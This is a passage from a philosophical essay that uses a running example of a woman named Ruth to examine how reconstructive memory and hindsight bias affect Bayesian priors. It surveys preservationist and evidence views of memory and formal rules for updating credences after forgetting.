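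Remembering an event well does not seem to prevent this. In *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events*, Levine, Murphy and colleagues (2021) followed 571 people after the 2016 US election and 733 after Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. After controlling for how important people found the event, they found no link between how accurately people remembered facts and how accurately they remembered their feelings. The American group included 33 people with exceptional memories for their own lives, who remembered facts about the election better than others did but were no better at remembering their own feelings. Credences aren't feelings, but Ruth may likewise remember the quarrel well and still misremember her September opinion about it.

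### Decisions made minutes earlier

All of these delays lasted at least a week, but Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) found distortions within minutes. Their paper, *I would not have done that*, reports three experiments with 500 people in total.

In the first, people searched a grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for each white square they touched. After three more rounds, they saw the solution to the first round and tried to repeat their original guesses for a bonus of up to $2. They had originally touched 13.8 white squares on average, but touched only 8.6 when repeating their guesses a median of just over two minutes later. Most realized they had touched fewer, but those who thought they had touched the same number had touched 4.9 fewer.

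Sawa and colleagues gave half of the participants later grids that were all symmetrical, which made them easier to solve. These participants recalled about as many first-round errors as everyone else, although the researchers had expected them to remember that round as if they had known about the symmetry all along. The missing errors might also reflect ordinary forgetting, since a person who forgets some guesses will usually forget some wrong ones.

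The second experiment avoided this problem by requiring exactly one choice on each of 60 trials. People chose between three boxes, each labelled with a word and a number from one to five. One box held the number of gems shown on its label, and the others held worthless stones. For each person, one of the three positions never contained gems. People gradually learned to avoid it, though only 22 percent mentioned any such pattern afterwards. After the 60 trials, everyone saw the same sets of boxes again and tried to repeat their original choices.

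They repeated 66 percent of them, when guessing would have given 33 percent. They did better on trials where they had found gems (70 percent) than stones (63 percent). When recalling, they also tended to avoid the useless position from the first trials, as if they had known about it before they could have learned it. Overall, they chose that position only slightly less often when recalling (24 percent) than originally (25 percent), so the main evidence is that their recalled choices showed no learning curve.

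The mistakes are more informative. When people had found gems but misremembered which box they chose, they picked the useless position, one of the two wrong boxes, only 40 percent of the time. Across all misremembered choices, they picked the higher-numbered of the two wrong boxes 65 percent of the time. They had also favoured higher numbers when first choosing, which makes sense because gems were worth points and stones carried no penalty.

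Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember deciding, what they believe they would have decided, and what they would decide now. They infer this from the pattern of errors without fitting a mathematical model, so they can't say how much each source contributes. The last two sources are also hard to tell apart, because the easiest way to work out what one would have decided may be to decide again. Deciding again is efficient if a person's way of deciding has barely changed, but it fails when they have learned something important since.

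In the third experiment, the researchers told people about the useless position before the recall stage and marked the box that had held the gems. If people had been knowingly claiming successes, this should have made the bias worse, but it stayed about the same size. The learning curve, however, reappeared in their recalled choices. Because they could see the answer, people could no longer ask themselves which box they would pick now, and they may have found it easier to discount what they had learned since. They were still more confident when correctly recalling a success than when correctly recalling a failure.

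These people were recalling choices. Someone might choose the left-hand box with a credence of 0.4 or 0.9 that it holds gems, and they could not later work out which credence they had from remembering the choice alone. Ruth's task is harder because she wants to recall the credence itself.

### Counting the news twice

If Ruth's recollected credence already reflects the news about the party, she counts the news twice when she uses that credence as her prior and then updates on the news. This resembles counting background expectations twice, except that here she double-counts the new evidence.

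The calculation is simplest in odds, the credence that there was a quarrel divided by the credence that there wasn't. Ruth's September odds were 3 to 7. Daniel is four times as likely to decline if there was a quarrel (0.8 against 0.2), so the news should multiply her odds by 4:

3/7 × 4 = 12/7, a credence of about 0.63

If she now misremembers 0.63 as her September credence, she multiplies by 4 again:

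12/7 × 4 = 48/7, a credence of about 0.87

Usually only part of the news will have affected her recollection. If c is that fraction, from 0 for none to 1 for all, her recollected odds are 3/7 × 4ᶜ, and updating on the news raises them to 3/7 × 4¹⁺ᶜ.

| c | Credence she recollects | Credence after updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

If she repeated the full mistake whenever she thought about Daniel, her credence would approach certainty, reaching 0.96 once she had counted the news three times. She would have no obvious reason to stop, because people who don't notice that their beliefs have changed can easily think they haven't yet taken the evidence into account. None of these experiments tested whether people update from a contaminated recollection, so how often this happens is unknown.

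A contaminated recollection also makes the news seem less surprising than it was. With a credence of 0.3, Ruth should have given Daniel a 0.38 probability of declining. If she thinks her credence was 0.63, she will believe she gave it a probability of 0.58, and so see less reason to question her judgement of people. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had been surprised more often than they remembered. They reported that 10 percent of the events they had originally given no chance went on to happen, but that very few of the events they remembered putting below 30 percent did.

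### Doing without the old credence

The bias is partial, and people can reduce it by first recalling what they knew at the time. A written record, such as the logs forecasters keep of their predictions, is safer. But Ruth would need to note what the figure already took into account, as with her diary entry about the party.

Ruth may not need the old figure. If she moved from 0.3 to 0.63 when she heard the news, she has done what conditionalization requires, and she can start from 0.63 next time even if she misremembers what she thought in September. Hoffrage and colleagues regard hindsight bias as a by-product of useful learning. Kreis and colleagues describe an earlier finding that people whose recollections shifted also made better estimates of new things.

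Fischhoff and Beyth considered a similar reply, that people need the right probabilities now and don't need to remember their old ones. They rejected it because they thought learning from experience usually has to be partly conscious, and people's probabilities in hindsight are generally wrong too. The first reason applies when Ruth wants to know how good her judgement was, but it doesn't show that she needs her old credence to update. The second would make 0.63 a bad starting point if she had overreacted to the news, but remembering 0.3 would help only if she also weighed the news again.

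She might have to do that if the news turned out to be false. Suppose she learns in November that Daniel never declined and that his reply had gone astray. She can recover her September odds without remembering them, by dividing her current odds of 12 to 7 by 4 to get 3 to 7. But she has to remember how much weight she gave the news and that she counted it only once.

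## Whether a memory is evidence or a preserved belief

If Ruth can start from 0.63 without remembering what she thought in September, her opinion must have survived by some means other than recall. This matters for premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that old credences reach the present only through memory. "Through memory" could mean that Ruth's credence of 0.3 stayed with her until October, or that she recalled it then. The sceptic needs the second meaning, because premise 3 is about what happens in recall.

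Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of justified beliefs, meaning beliefs a person has good enough reason to hold. They have two main views of what memory contributes.

On the evidence picture, a memory is something Ruth has now, and she has to judge what it shows about the past, as she would judge a witness's report. If she seems to remember that Daniel and the groom were at school together, her only evidence is that she seems to remember it. Whether she should believe it depends on her reasons for trusting her memory and her earlier judgement.

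Preservationism is the view that memory keeps a belief in place along with whatever justified it. Ruth learned about the school from Daniel's mother and has believed what she heard ever since, so when the subject comes up, she doesn't consult her memory as evidence. Some philosophers also use the name for a separate claim, that memory can't create new justification.

Tyler Burge, a prominent defender of preservation, starts from the premise that "any reasoning in time must rely on memory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). By the time Ruth divides 0.24 by 0.38, she is no longer thinking about how she got either number. Burge holds that memory preserves the support for the earlier steps while she takes the later ones. If she had to treat each earlier step as a report and check it, the check would also take several steps, and she would have to check those too. This is a good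 reason to think that memory preserves beliefs over a few seconds, but it might not preserve a credence from September to October in the same way.

### The detective and his diary

Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), argues that remembering a conclusion is different from reading it in an old diary. In his example, a detective studies some clues, concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without thinking of the clues again. The chief doesn't know the clues, so his belief depends on his reasons for trusting the detective, but the detective's own belief still seems to depend on whether the clues were any good. Years later, having forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, the detective reads in his diary that it was Plum. He is now in the same position as the chief and needs a reason to trust the entry, even though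 he wrote it.

Barnett supports this with two cases. In the first, Sherlock tells you one thing and Clouseau another. Sherlock has good reasons for his claim and Clouseau has bad ones, but you have no evidence about which of them is more reliable. Believing only Sherlock would be irrational, so your two beliefs must be equally justified. In the second, you came to believe one thing on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without going over your reasons, though you haven't forgotten any of them. You could rationally keep Monday's belief and give up Tuesday's, because the bad reasons are still available to you. Since you seem to remember both conclusions, the evidence picture wrongly implies that the two beliefs are equally justified.

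The argument's first assumption is that a belief is justified by the reasons for which the person holds it. Its second is that the detective still believes it was Plum because of the clues, even when he isn't thinking about them. The second is the weaker one, and the philosopher John Pollock denied it. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so by the end of a long argument they are no longer thinking of its beginning. Pollock concluded that only current thoughts can be reasons for a current thought. On Pollock's view, when the detective recalls that it was Plum, his reason is that he seems to remember it.

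Barnett answers that if stored beliefs can't be anyone's reasons, they are hardly beliefs, and are more like notes in a pocket. He adds that people's reasons for a long-held opinion don't seem to change whenever their attention shifts. His answer is persuasive as long as people have stored beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Matthew Frise that they may not. On one leading theory, believing something requires a mental representation of it, and Frise argues that human memory doesn't store many of these. That would strengthen Pollock's position considerably.

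But the theory fits credences poorly. Ruth seems to have a credence of 0.3 because of her dispositions, such as which bets she would accept and how surprised she would be to hear of a quarrel, rather than because the number is written somewhere in her head. Those dispositions could last from September to October even if she never thought about Daniel in between.

### Forgotten grounds

Barnett deliberately keeps to easy cases, in which a person retains both a belief and the reasons for it over a fairly short time. But people often keep a belief after forgetting their reasons for it. If Ruth has forgotten who told her that Daniel and the groom were at school together, she still seems justified in believing it. The problem of forgotten evidence is to explain why. Preservationists can say that her belief was justified when she formed it and that memory has preserved that justification. Defenders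 of the time-slice view can't accept this explanation, because it makes her present justification depend directly on the past.

The evidence picture gives another answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* credits to Earl Conee and Richard Feldman. Ruth has reason to think that she usually believes things on good grounds, so the fact that she holds this belief is evidence that she once had grounds for it, and therefore that it is true. If nine in ten of her beliefs of this sort have turned out to be right, she might give it a credence of 0.9.

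But she would then give it 0.9 whether she had heard it from Daniel's mother or from a guest who was guessing. Many philosophers object that forgetting a bad source can't make a belief any better or, as Jackson puts it, "garbage in, garbage out". Feldman and Matthew McGrath reply that once Ruth has forgotten what was wrong with the source, she has no reason to drop the belief. This seems right about what she should do now, since she can no longer tell her well-founded beliefs from her badly founded ones, just as the detective can't tell from a bare diary entry how good his clues were. Barnett expects the diary model to help with cases of forgotten evidence.

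Forgetting also makes a preserved credence hard to correct. Suppose Ruth learns that one of the wedding guests is a habitual liar, but doesn't remember that this guest told her about the school. Either her belief about the school stays justified without the evidence that supported it, or she loses her justification by learning something that seems to have nothing to do with the school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for preservationism. In Bayesian terms, her credence still includes the liar's testimony, and she can't divide it out as she could the news about the party, because she doesn't know it is there.

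Ruth also can't simply combine the two views. If she keeps her credence of 0.3 and then treats her memory of having thought a quarrel unlikely as further evidence against one, she counts her September reasons twice. McGrath answers a similar objection to his own view by saying that a belief can have two sources of support without being better supported than it would be with one.

### Reproduced and reconstructed beliefs

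If a memory is evidence, reconstruction makes it less informative. Ruth can allow for this if she knows roughly how much her memory adds, as she would for a witness who had read about the event in the newspapers. Reconstruction is a more basic problem for the view that a memory is a preserved belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if memory typically alters what enters it, it may not preserve many beliefs at all.

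Salvaggio, in *The Justification of Reconstructive and Reproductive Memory Beliefs*, responds by limiting preservation to beliefs that memory reproduces, which are recalled much as they were stored. She thinks this is typical of semantic memory. A reproduced belief is justified if it was justified when the person stored it. Episodic memory typically reconstructs beliefs from traces and general knowledge, and a reconstructed belief is justified if the beliefs used to form it are justified at the time of recall. In both cases, the process must also tend to produce true beliefs from true ones.

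For example, someone might "remember" a book on their office desk last Thursday because they believe that they usually leave books there and that Thursday was a typical day. Their belief that the book was there is justified if those two beliefs are. In another of Salvaggio's examples, someone reads in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that graduate students have started using typewriters. They know it is a joke but believe it anyway, and later forget where they read it. When they try to picture a graduate student office, they seem to remember a typewriter. However vivid the memory, they aren't justified in believing the typewriter was there, because the memory came from an unjustified belief.

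The weakest premise is that reconstruction is a kind of inference from beliefs. Reconstruction draws partly on a trace, and Salvaggio leaves open whether traces have the kind of content beliefs have. Her division between semantic and episodic memory also seems too sharp. In studying hindsight bias, Hoffrage and colleagues found that people's factual knowledge shifted towards an answer they had been given, so semantic memory doesn't always reproduce what was originally stored.

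Even a justified memory may provide no further evidence for the belief that shaped it. Suppose that by December Ruth has good reason to believe that Daniel and the groom quarrelled, and that this belief makes her remember his exit as abrupt. By Salvaggio's standard, she may be justified in believing that he left abruptly. But she can't use the abrupt exit as further evidence of a quarrel, because she remembers it that way only because she already believes they quarrelled.

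### Details that recall fills in

Generationists think that memory can create justification as well as preserve it. In one of their examples, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Clifford drives past roadworks with his mind on other things. When a friend later asks whether construction on the freeway has begun, Clifford recalls seeing the roadworks and believes for the first time that it has. Critics reply that he already had a reason for this belief when he saw the roadworks, and that memory only let him use it.

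Memories of details that a person never saw are better evidence for generationism. Strickland and Keil (2011) showed people videos of a man kicking a ball, some of which left out the moment of contact. In one experiment, 74 percent of people wrongly reported having seen that moment when the video went on to show the ball in flight, compared with 51 percent when it went on to show something irrelevant, such as a person walking. Work by Kominsky and colleagues (2021) suggests that memory fills the gap when the movement before and after it seems continuous, even if the event is unfamiliar.

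Some generationists use these findings to argue that a viewer has no justification for believing that the foot touched the ball until memory supplies that detail. They hold that the belief can be justified, because what the viewer did see implies it. They also hold that memory supplies the detail by applying a built-in principle about how objects move, which ordinary reasoning can't use.

The premise about ordinary reasoning is the weakest. Anyone who sees a man swing his foot at a ball and then sees the ball flying away can work out that he kicked it. The argument is stronger for details that are hard to work out, such as the exact path of a shot that a footballer lost sight of, though it is less clear that a person should believe those. In either case, the filled-in detail comes from the rest of the scene, so it isn't separate evidence of what happened.

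### Memories shaped by wishes and beliefs

Teng, in *The Justificatory Power of Memory Experience*, argues that whether a reconstructed memory can justify a belief depends partly on what shaped it. In Teng's main example, a man called Ang lives in a city that requires masks in public. When asked whether he has complied, he seems to remember wearing a mask on a recent walk. He wasn't wearing one, and the memory comes from his wish to think well of himself. Teng holds that it doesn't justify him in believing that he wore a mask, though it may justify him in believing that he took the walk. The same would be true if the memory came from an unjustified belief that he always wore one. Ang is invented, but Teng cites evidence that college students remember getting more A grades in high school than they did.

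Teng takes a different view of someone who seems to remember "sleep" from a list of related words that didn't include it. This error can arise entirely within the memory system, without the person's desires or beliefs influencing it at the time of recall. Such a memory can justify a belief even if it is poorly based and comes from an unreliable process.

The argument's two premises are that only a person's own thinking can count against what they are justified in believing, and that processes confined to the memory system aren't the person's own thinking. To support the first, Teng imagines that your partner jumps to a conclusion and implants it in your mind. Your partner's bad reasoning doesn't seem to count against you as your own would. Teng also argues that if memories had to come from a reliable process, we might have to give up far too many of our beliefs about the past.

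The weakest part of this argument is the boundary between a person's thinking and the workings of their memory system, which Teng acknowledges is hard to define. Ruth's memory of an abrupt exit might come from her present suspicion or from a stored impression of how offended guests behave, and she cannot tell which.

A Bayesian also has to consider how often such errors occur, whether they come from a wish or from the memory system, because the likelihoods depend on that frequency.

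### Whether recall gives knowledge

In *You don't know what happened*, Frise accepts that episodic memory can give people strong justification for their beliefs about the past, but argues that it rarely gives them knowledge. His first argument relies on the principle that a person doesn't know something if their justification essentially depends on a falsehood. Suppose you see shoes outside that look like yours and conclude that your shoes are outside. The shoes you see are your housemate's, but yours are also outside, where you can't see them. Your belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

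Frise thinks that most people's trust in episodic memory depends on a falsehood in the same way. They assume that memory works like an archive, keeping faithful copies of what they experienced. Without this assumption, he argues, they would have no explanation for why recalling fireworks on the Fourth of July is a reason to think they saw any.

This claim about what people rely on is the argument's weakest premise. Someone with no theory of how memory stores things might still trust their memory because they usually find their keys where they remember leaving them.

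Frise anticipates this reply in his second argument. He holds that memory misrepresents the past fairly often, even if it is usually accurate. People who know this have a reason for doubt, which leaves them with slightly less justification than knowledge requires. Others can have enough justification only by relying on the false assumption that memory is rarely wrong.

The weakest premise here is that knowledge requires so much justification that a small general doubt rules it out. How much a person should doubt a memory also depends on what they are remembering. Ruth has less reason to doubt that Daniel left before the speeches than that he left abruptly.

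Even if Frise is right, Ruth can use her episodic memories in Bayesian reasoning. If she doesn't know that Daniel left abruptly, she shouldn't update as though she had learned it. But she knows that she seems to remember it, and she can update on that by comparing how likely she would be to have this memory if he had left abruptly and if he hadn't. This is how the evidence picture recommends treating the memory. Frise suggests that his arguments may not apply to semantic memory, so they don't give her the same reason to treat her belief about the school this way.

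### What depends on recalling events

The two pictures suit different parts of what Ruth believes in October.

| Part of Ruth's belief-state | Does it depend on recalling events? |
|---|---|
| The credence in a quarrel that she has kept since September | No |
| Her belief that the two men were at school together | No |
| Her sense of how Daniel behaves when he is angry | Only if she works it out again from particular occasions |
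| Her credence that he left abruptly, which she had never considered before | Yes |
| Her idea of what she thought in September | Often, though she may also work it out from what she knows now |

The first two rows show that premise 2 is false if it means that every old credence has to be recalled. Some people with amnesia can't recall events from their lives but still hold beliefs about themselves. Ruth may have formed her credence by thinking about the wedding, but she can keep it without thinking about the wedding again. The evidence that recall reconstructs events therefore doesn't show that her credence has changed.

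A retained credence might still fade or shift for other reasons, and it can serve as Ruth's prior only if she uses it. The news about the party gives her a reason to think back to the wedding. If she then forms a new opinion from what she recalls, instead of revising the one she already had, her starting point depends on recall, and the sceptic's argument applies to her on that occasion.

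## Relating earlier and later credences when memory has changed

Conditionalization covers only one kind of change, in which a person learns something new and keeps all their earlier evidence. If Ruth's memory of the wedding has lost some details and gained others by October, the rule can't take her from her September credences to her present ones. Philosophers have proposed several other rules that might. If one of them works, her earlier and later belief-states can still stand in a definite formal relation, and the sceptic's conclusion is false even if recall changes memories.

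### Certainties that can't be lost

Ruth has porridge for breakfast about two days in five, so before she goes downstairs one Monday, her credence that she will have porridge is 0.4. She has porridge, and while she is eating it she is certain that she is. A year later she remembers nothing about that breakfast, so her credence that she had porridge that day should again be 0.4.

Conditionalization doesn't allow this. Once Ruth is certain that she had porridge, her credence in every other breakfast is zero. Learning something new, E, can only eliminate more possibilities and scale up those that remain:

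P(porridge | E) = P(porridge and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

Under conditionalization, someone who becomes certain of what she ate for breakfast has to stay certain of it for the rest of her life. The rule assumes that evidence accumulates and is never lost. Smith (2013) points out in *Quitting Certainties* that forgetting, even if it is a failing, isn't a failure of rationality.

Giving Ruth a credence of 0.999 at breakfast instead of 1 doesn't help much. Conditionalization could then lower her credence, but only if she learned something that counted against porridge. Noticing that she can't remember the meal doesn't count against porridge, because she would have forgotten toast just as easily.

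Defenders of conditionalization can reply that it describes ideal thinkers, who never forget anything. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, accepts this as a reasonable reading of the rule but adds that one might still want a rule for less-than-ideal thinkers. Anyone asking whether human memory can supply priors would want such a rule, because people forget.

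### Two roads to Shangri-La

Ruth has lost her memory of the breakfast, but the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which someone's certainty should apparently fall even though their memory is intact. Spohn (2017) retells it in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*. Suppose Ruth is travelling to Shangri-La, and its guardians toss a fair coin to choose her route. If it lands heads, she goes over the Golden Mountains, and if it lands tails, she crosses the Misty Sea. She knows that when people arrive by sea, the guardians replace their memory of the voyage with a memory of the mountains. People who arrive over the mountains keep their memories.

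The coin lands heads. Ruth's credence that she is taking the mountain route is 0.5 before she sets out and 1 while she is walking through the mountains. When she arrives, her credence seemingly should return to 0.5. She remembers the mountains vividly, but she would remember them just as vividly if she had come by sea.

Her memory is unaltered, and she has learned nothing on arrival that she didn't expect. Conditionalization would keep her credence at 1. Her credence falls only because of what would have happened to her on the other route.

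Spohn mentions one dissenter from this verdict, Hawley, who argues that a mountain traveller loses no information at the border and so should remain certain. Spohn agrees that she loses none, but replies that she must also consider how she could have acquired her memory. If she had forgotten about the guardians' practice, she should believe she came over the mountains, whichever way she had actually come. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, also dispute the limits Arntzenius claimed to have found in the principles relating present and future credences. The blog post *person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that such cases don't require any departure from conditionalizing on evidence.

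Ruth can reach a credence of 0.5 by conditionalizing if she starts from the credences she had before she set out, but not if she starts from the certainty she had on the mountain path. Before she set out, she was already certain that she would end up with a memory of the mountains, so having one gives her no evidence about her route.

The same calculation works when false memories are less common. Suppose that the guardians replace a sea traveller's memory with probability r and otherwise leave it alone. If Ruth arrives remembering the mountains, then:

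credence in the mountain route = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × r) = 1 / (1 + r)

| Probability of false replacement (r) | Credence in the remembered route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Shangri-La is the extreme case in the bottom row. If the guardians replace the memories of only one in 20 sea travellers, Ruth can still be 95 percent confident that she came over the mountains. The mere possibility of a false memory therefore reduces confidence much less than the original story suggests.

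The formula assumes the two routes were equally likely to begin with. If the guardians sent only one traveller in ten over the mountains, an r of 0.05 would give Ruth a credence of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69. At the same error rate, she should trust a memory less if the event was unlikely to begin with.

### Going back to an earlier credence

Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, proposes that people who lose information should return to the credences they had before they gained it. If someone learns E and then forgets it, and nothing else changes, the rule is:

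P(A) after forgetting = P(A) before learning

A person's credence in A while they know E should equal their credence in A given E, both before they learn E and after they forget it.

In Bradley's example, a scientist called David thinks on Saturday that an experimental result, E, would strongly support a hypothesis, G. On Sunday he learns that E occurred, and by Monday he has forgotten this.

| David's credence | Saturday | Sunday | Monday |
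|---|---|---|---|
| In E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| In G given E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

On Saturday he also gives G a probability of 0.1 if E is false, so his overall credence in G is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On Monday he again gets 0.5.

Bradley uses three versions of Shangri-La to extend the rule to people who still have a memory but have lost confidence in it. The guardians might erase everyone's memory of the journey, give false memories to those who took one of the routes, or leave all memories alone and impair everyone's ability to reason from them. In each version, the traveller should return to a credence of 0.5. Someone with only partial doubts should go part of the way back. Suppose David's credence in E had been 0.6 before he learned it, and he is now only half confident that he can reason from it. Bradley would treat him as having a credence of 0.8 in E.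 With his other figures unchanged, his credence in G would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, halfway between the 0.58 he would have started with and 0.9.

The main objection is that people who doubt their memory may not know which credence to return to. Bradley suggests they could work it out again by the method they first used. If several starting credences would have been reasonable, they could average the ones they might have had, weighting each by how likely they think they were to have had it. If David thinks his Saturday credence in G was equally likely to have been 0.5 or 0.3, he should now adopt 0.4.

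A prior for a coin toss is easy to reconstruct, but Ruth's September opinion of a quarrel is much harder because it reflected years of knowing Daniel. Research on hindsight bias found that people who reconstruct a forgotten judgement tend to use what they have learned since, so Ruth could easily arrive at a credence she didn't hold in September.

### Comparing certainties

Michael Titelbaum's rule can relate any two moments in a person's life. Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, uses the Shangri-La example to argue that standard Bayesian methods fail when people forget, and proposes Generalized Conditionalization. To apply it, list everything the person was certain of at the earlier time but not at the later one ("lost"), and everything they are certain of at the later time but were not at the earlier one ("gained"). Then, as long as neither list had a credence of zero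 at the time when the person wasn't certain of it:

later credence in A given what was lost = earlier credence in A given what was gained

If the person has lost no certainties, the rule is ordinary conditionalization. Smith illustrates the rule with someone who rolls a die, sees a six, and has forgotten the result a year later. Before the roll, their credence in a six was 1/6. If none of their other relevant certainties have changed, they are back to the ones they had before the roll, so their credence should again be 1/6. Ruth's credence in porridge returns to 0.4 for the same reason.

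This works because the comparison is with a time before the person knew the answer. Comparing the moment they saw the six with a year later is much less informative. By then they have lost the certainty that the die landed on six, so the rule requires only that their later credences given a six match the ones they had when they saw it. A later credence in a six of 1/6, 1/2 or 0.9 would meet this requirement.

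Smith's main objection is that memories usually fade gradually. A few weeks after the roll, the person might be very slightly less than certain that it was a six. Under the rule, if nothing else relevant has changed, their credence should then drop from 1 to 1/6. A defender of the rule could answer that the person is still certain that they seem to remember a six, which might justify a credence of 0.99. But the person will eventually become a little unsure of that too, and their credence should then drop from 0.99 to 1/6. To explain a smooth decline, the defender would need a long series of certainties that disappear one at a time.

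Titelbaum doesn't claim that the framework fits every situation. It may be correct for widely separated moments, such as before the roll and a year after it, even if it is wrong for moments in between.

### Forgetting by degrees

Richard Jeffrey developed a rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, for updating credences when experience changes them without making anything certain. Suppose Ruth sees a man across a dark car park, and her credence that he is Daniel rises from 0.2 to 0.7. She hasn't learned for certain that he is Daniel, so she can't conditionalize on it. Instead, she divides the possibilities into a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. Here they are that the man is Daniel and that he isn't. What she sees changes her credence in each alternative, but not her conditional credences given each alternative. If she thought that Daniel would wave to her with probability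 0.9 and someone else would with probability 0.1, she still does.

Spohn proposes the same formula as a rule of forgetting. Write P for the person's old credences, P' for the new ones and F for each alternative in the partition:

P'(A) = sum over F of P(A | F) × P'(F)

Spohn's example of forgetting concerns the time of a bus, and some figures show how the rule works. Ruth has a lunch appointment in another town, and she believes with credence 0.95 that her bus leaves at 11 rather than 10. If it leaves at 11, she will be late with probability 0.8, and if it leaves at 10, with probability 0.1. Her credence that she will be late is:

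0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765

By the next day her memory of the timetable has faded, and she gives each time a credence of 0.5. She should now expect to be late with credence:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

She has learned nothing about the traffic or the length of the journey, so she keeps her opinions about those and changes only what depends on the departure time. Spohn reasons that people who can't help forgetting should at least change their credences as little as possible. The formula makes the smallest change that fits the new credences about the time, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Spohn doubts that the usual arguments for Jeffrey's rule, which appeal to betting losses or accuracy, apply to forgetting, because forgetting has no aim.

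Forgetting determines the 0.5, not the rule, and it could have produced any other number. Spohn describes someone who was unsure whether the bus left at 10 or 11, forgot that 10 was a possibility, and so came to believe that it left at 11. If this happened to Ruth, the rule would have her raise her credence in being late to 0.8. The rule adjusts her other opinions to fit the one that forgetting changed, even if forgetting has made her confident for no good reason.

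The rule also can't lower a credence of 1. If Ruth had been certain that the bus left at 11, her credence that it left at 10 would have been zero, and her credence in being late given that it left at 10 would have been undefined. The rule therefore doesn't cover the forgotten breakfast or the traveller who was certain of the mountains.

Spohn handles Shangri-La with a different principle, about how people should treat their own past opinions. If they think they were better informed at an earlier time, then given that they had a certain credence then, they should adopt it now. If they think they are better informed now, they should keep their present credence. Someone who has forgotten the date of a dentist's appointment should accept whatever date they believed yesterday. A traveller who has reached Shangri-La knows less about her route than she did on the way, but she can't tell which route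 she was certain of then. She can still return to the 0.5 she had at the start, if she remembers it. Spohn admits that this analysis is incomplete, because it compares only two moments at a time, while the traveller's position first improved and then got worse.

### A rule that fits any change

Spohn's rule holds the old conditional credences fixed, but people can forget those too. Besides forgetting the timetable, Ruth might forget how slow the 11 o'clock bus is. Spohn accepts this and responds that in that case forgetting has directly affected propositions besides the one about the departure time. The partition has to include those too, so it needs four alternatives instead of two.

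| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at 11, Ruth is late | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Leaves at 11, Ruth is on time | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Leaves at 10, Ruth is late | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Leaves at 10, Ruth is on time | 0.045 | 0.25 |

With only the two departure times in the partition, this change breaks the rule, because Ruth's credence in being late given that the bus leaves at 11 has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. With all four alternatives, it follows the rule. Each alternative now settles whether she is late, so her credence in being late given any one of them is 1 or 0, before and after. The formula merely adds up the new credences:

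1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.5

Any other four numbers that sum to 1 would also have passed. The triviality worry is that if we can choose the partition after seeing how someone's credences have changed, we can always make it fine enough for the change to comply with the rule, unless a credence has risen from zero. Changes caused by brainwashing would then comply as well as those caused by forgetting.

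Conditionalization becomes nearly as permissive if we can invent the evidence. Ruth's credence that the bus leaves at 11 fell from 0.95 to 0.5 when she forgot the timetable. We could describe this as the result of learning some proposition that was certain to be true if the bus left at 10 and had a 1 in 19 chance of being true if it left at 11:

leaves at 10: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

leaves at 11: 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.05

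The two products are equal, so conditionalizing on this proposition gives each of the two times a credence of 0.5. But nothing that happened to Ruth corresponds to the proposition.

The sceptic is therefore wrong if they claim that no formula connects a person's credences before and after a memory changes, since we can nearly always construct one. But a formula that would have fitted any other change equally well doesn't show that Ruth has kept anything from her earlier belief-state. To show that, a formula has to exclude some changes that could have happened.

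Spohn's rule does exclude some changes in credence if we choose the partition independently of the result, using what we know about the person's memory. If we know that Ruth forgot a timetable and have no reason to think that she forgot anything about the roads, the partition should contain only departure times. If she then changes her mind about the roads, she has broken the rule. The partition is harder to choose for a reconstructed memory, because a theme such as anger can affect what Ruth remembers about Daniel's face, the groom's behaviour and the tone of the conversation at once. The more of these details we include in the partition, the fewer changes the rule excludes.

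### A starting point outside memory

Ur-prior conditionalization removes the need to compare one belief-state with the next. It works like Pruss's Bayesian who keeps separate books of ur-priors and observations. At every moment, the person brings their total present evidence to bear on a fixed ur-prior:

present credence in A = ur-prior probability of A given present evidence

Meacham explains that the ur-prior rule can handle forgetting because evidence stops counting as soon as the person no longer has it. In Meacham's example, someone's credence that a coin landed heads is 0.5 before the toss, 1 after seeing the result and 0.5 after forgetting it. Ordinary conditionalization instead updates credences that already reflect everything the person has learned, so evidence can keep its influence after the person has forgotten it.

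Hedden defends the time-slice view in *Time-Slice Rationality* and wants to replace conditionalization with a rule of this kind. In Hedden's version, only one ur-prior is rational for anyone to have.

Apparent memories can enter as evidence too. Suppose that, leaving aside her memory of how Daniel left, Ruth's evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that he left abruptly. If he did, she would seem to remember an abrupt exit with probability 0.6. If he didn't, she would normally seem to remember one with probability 0.1. Her memory then raises her credence to:

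0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

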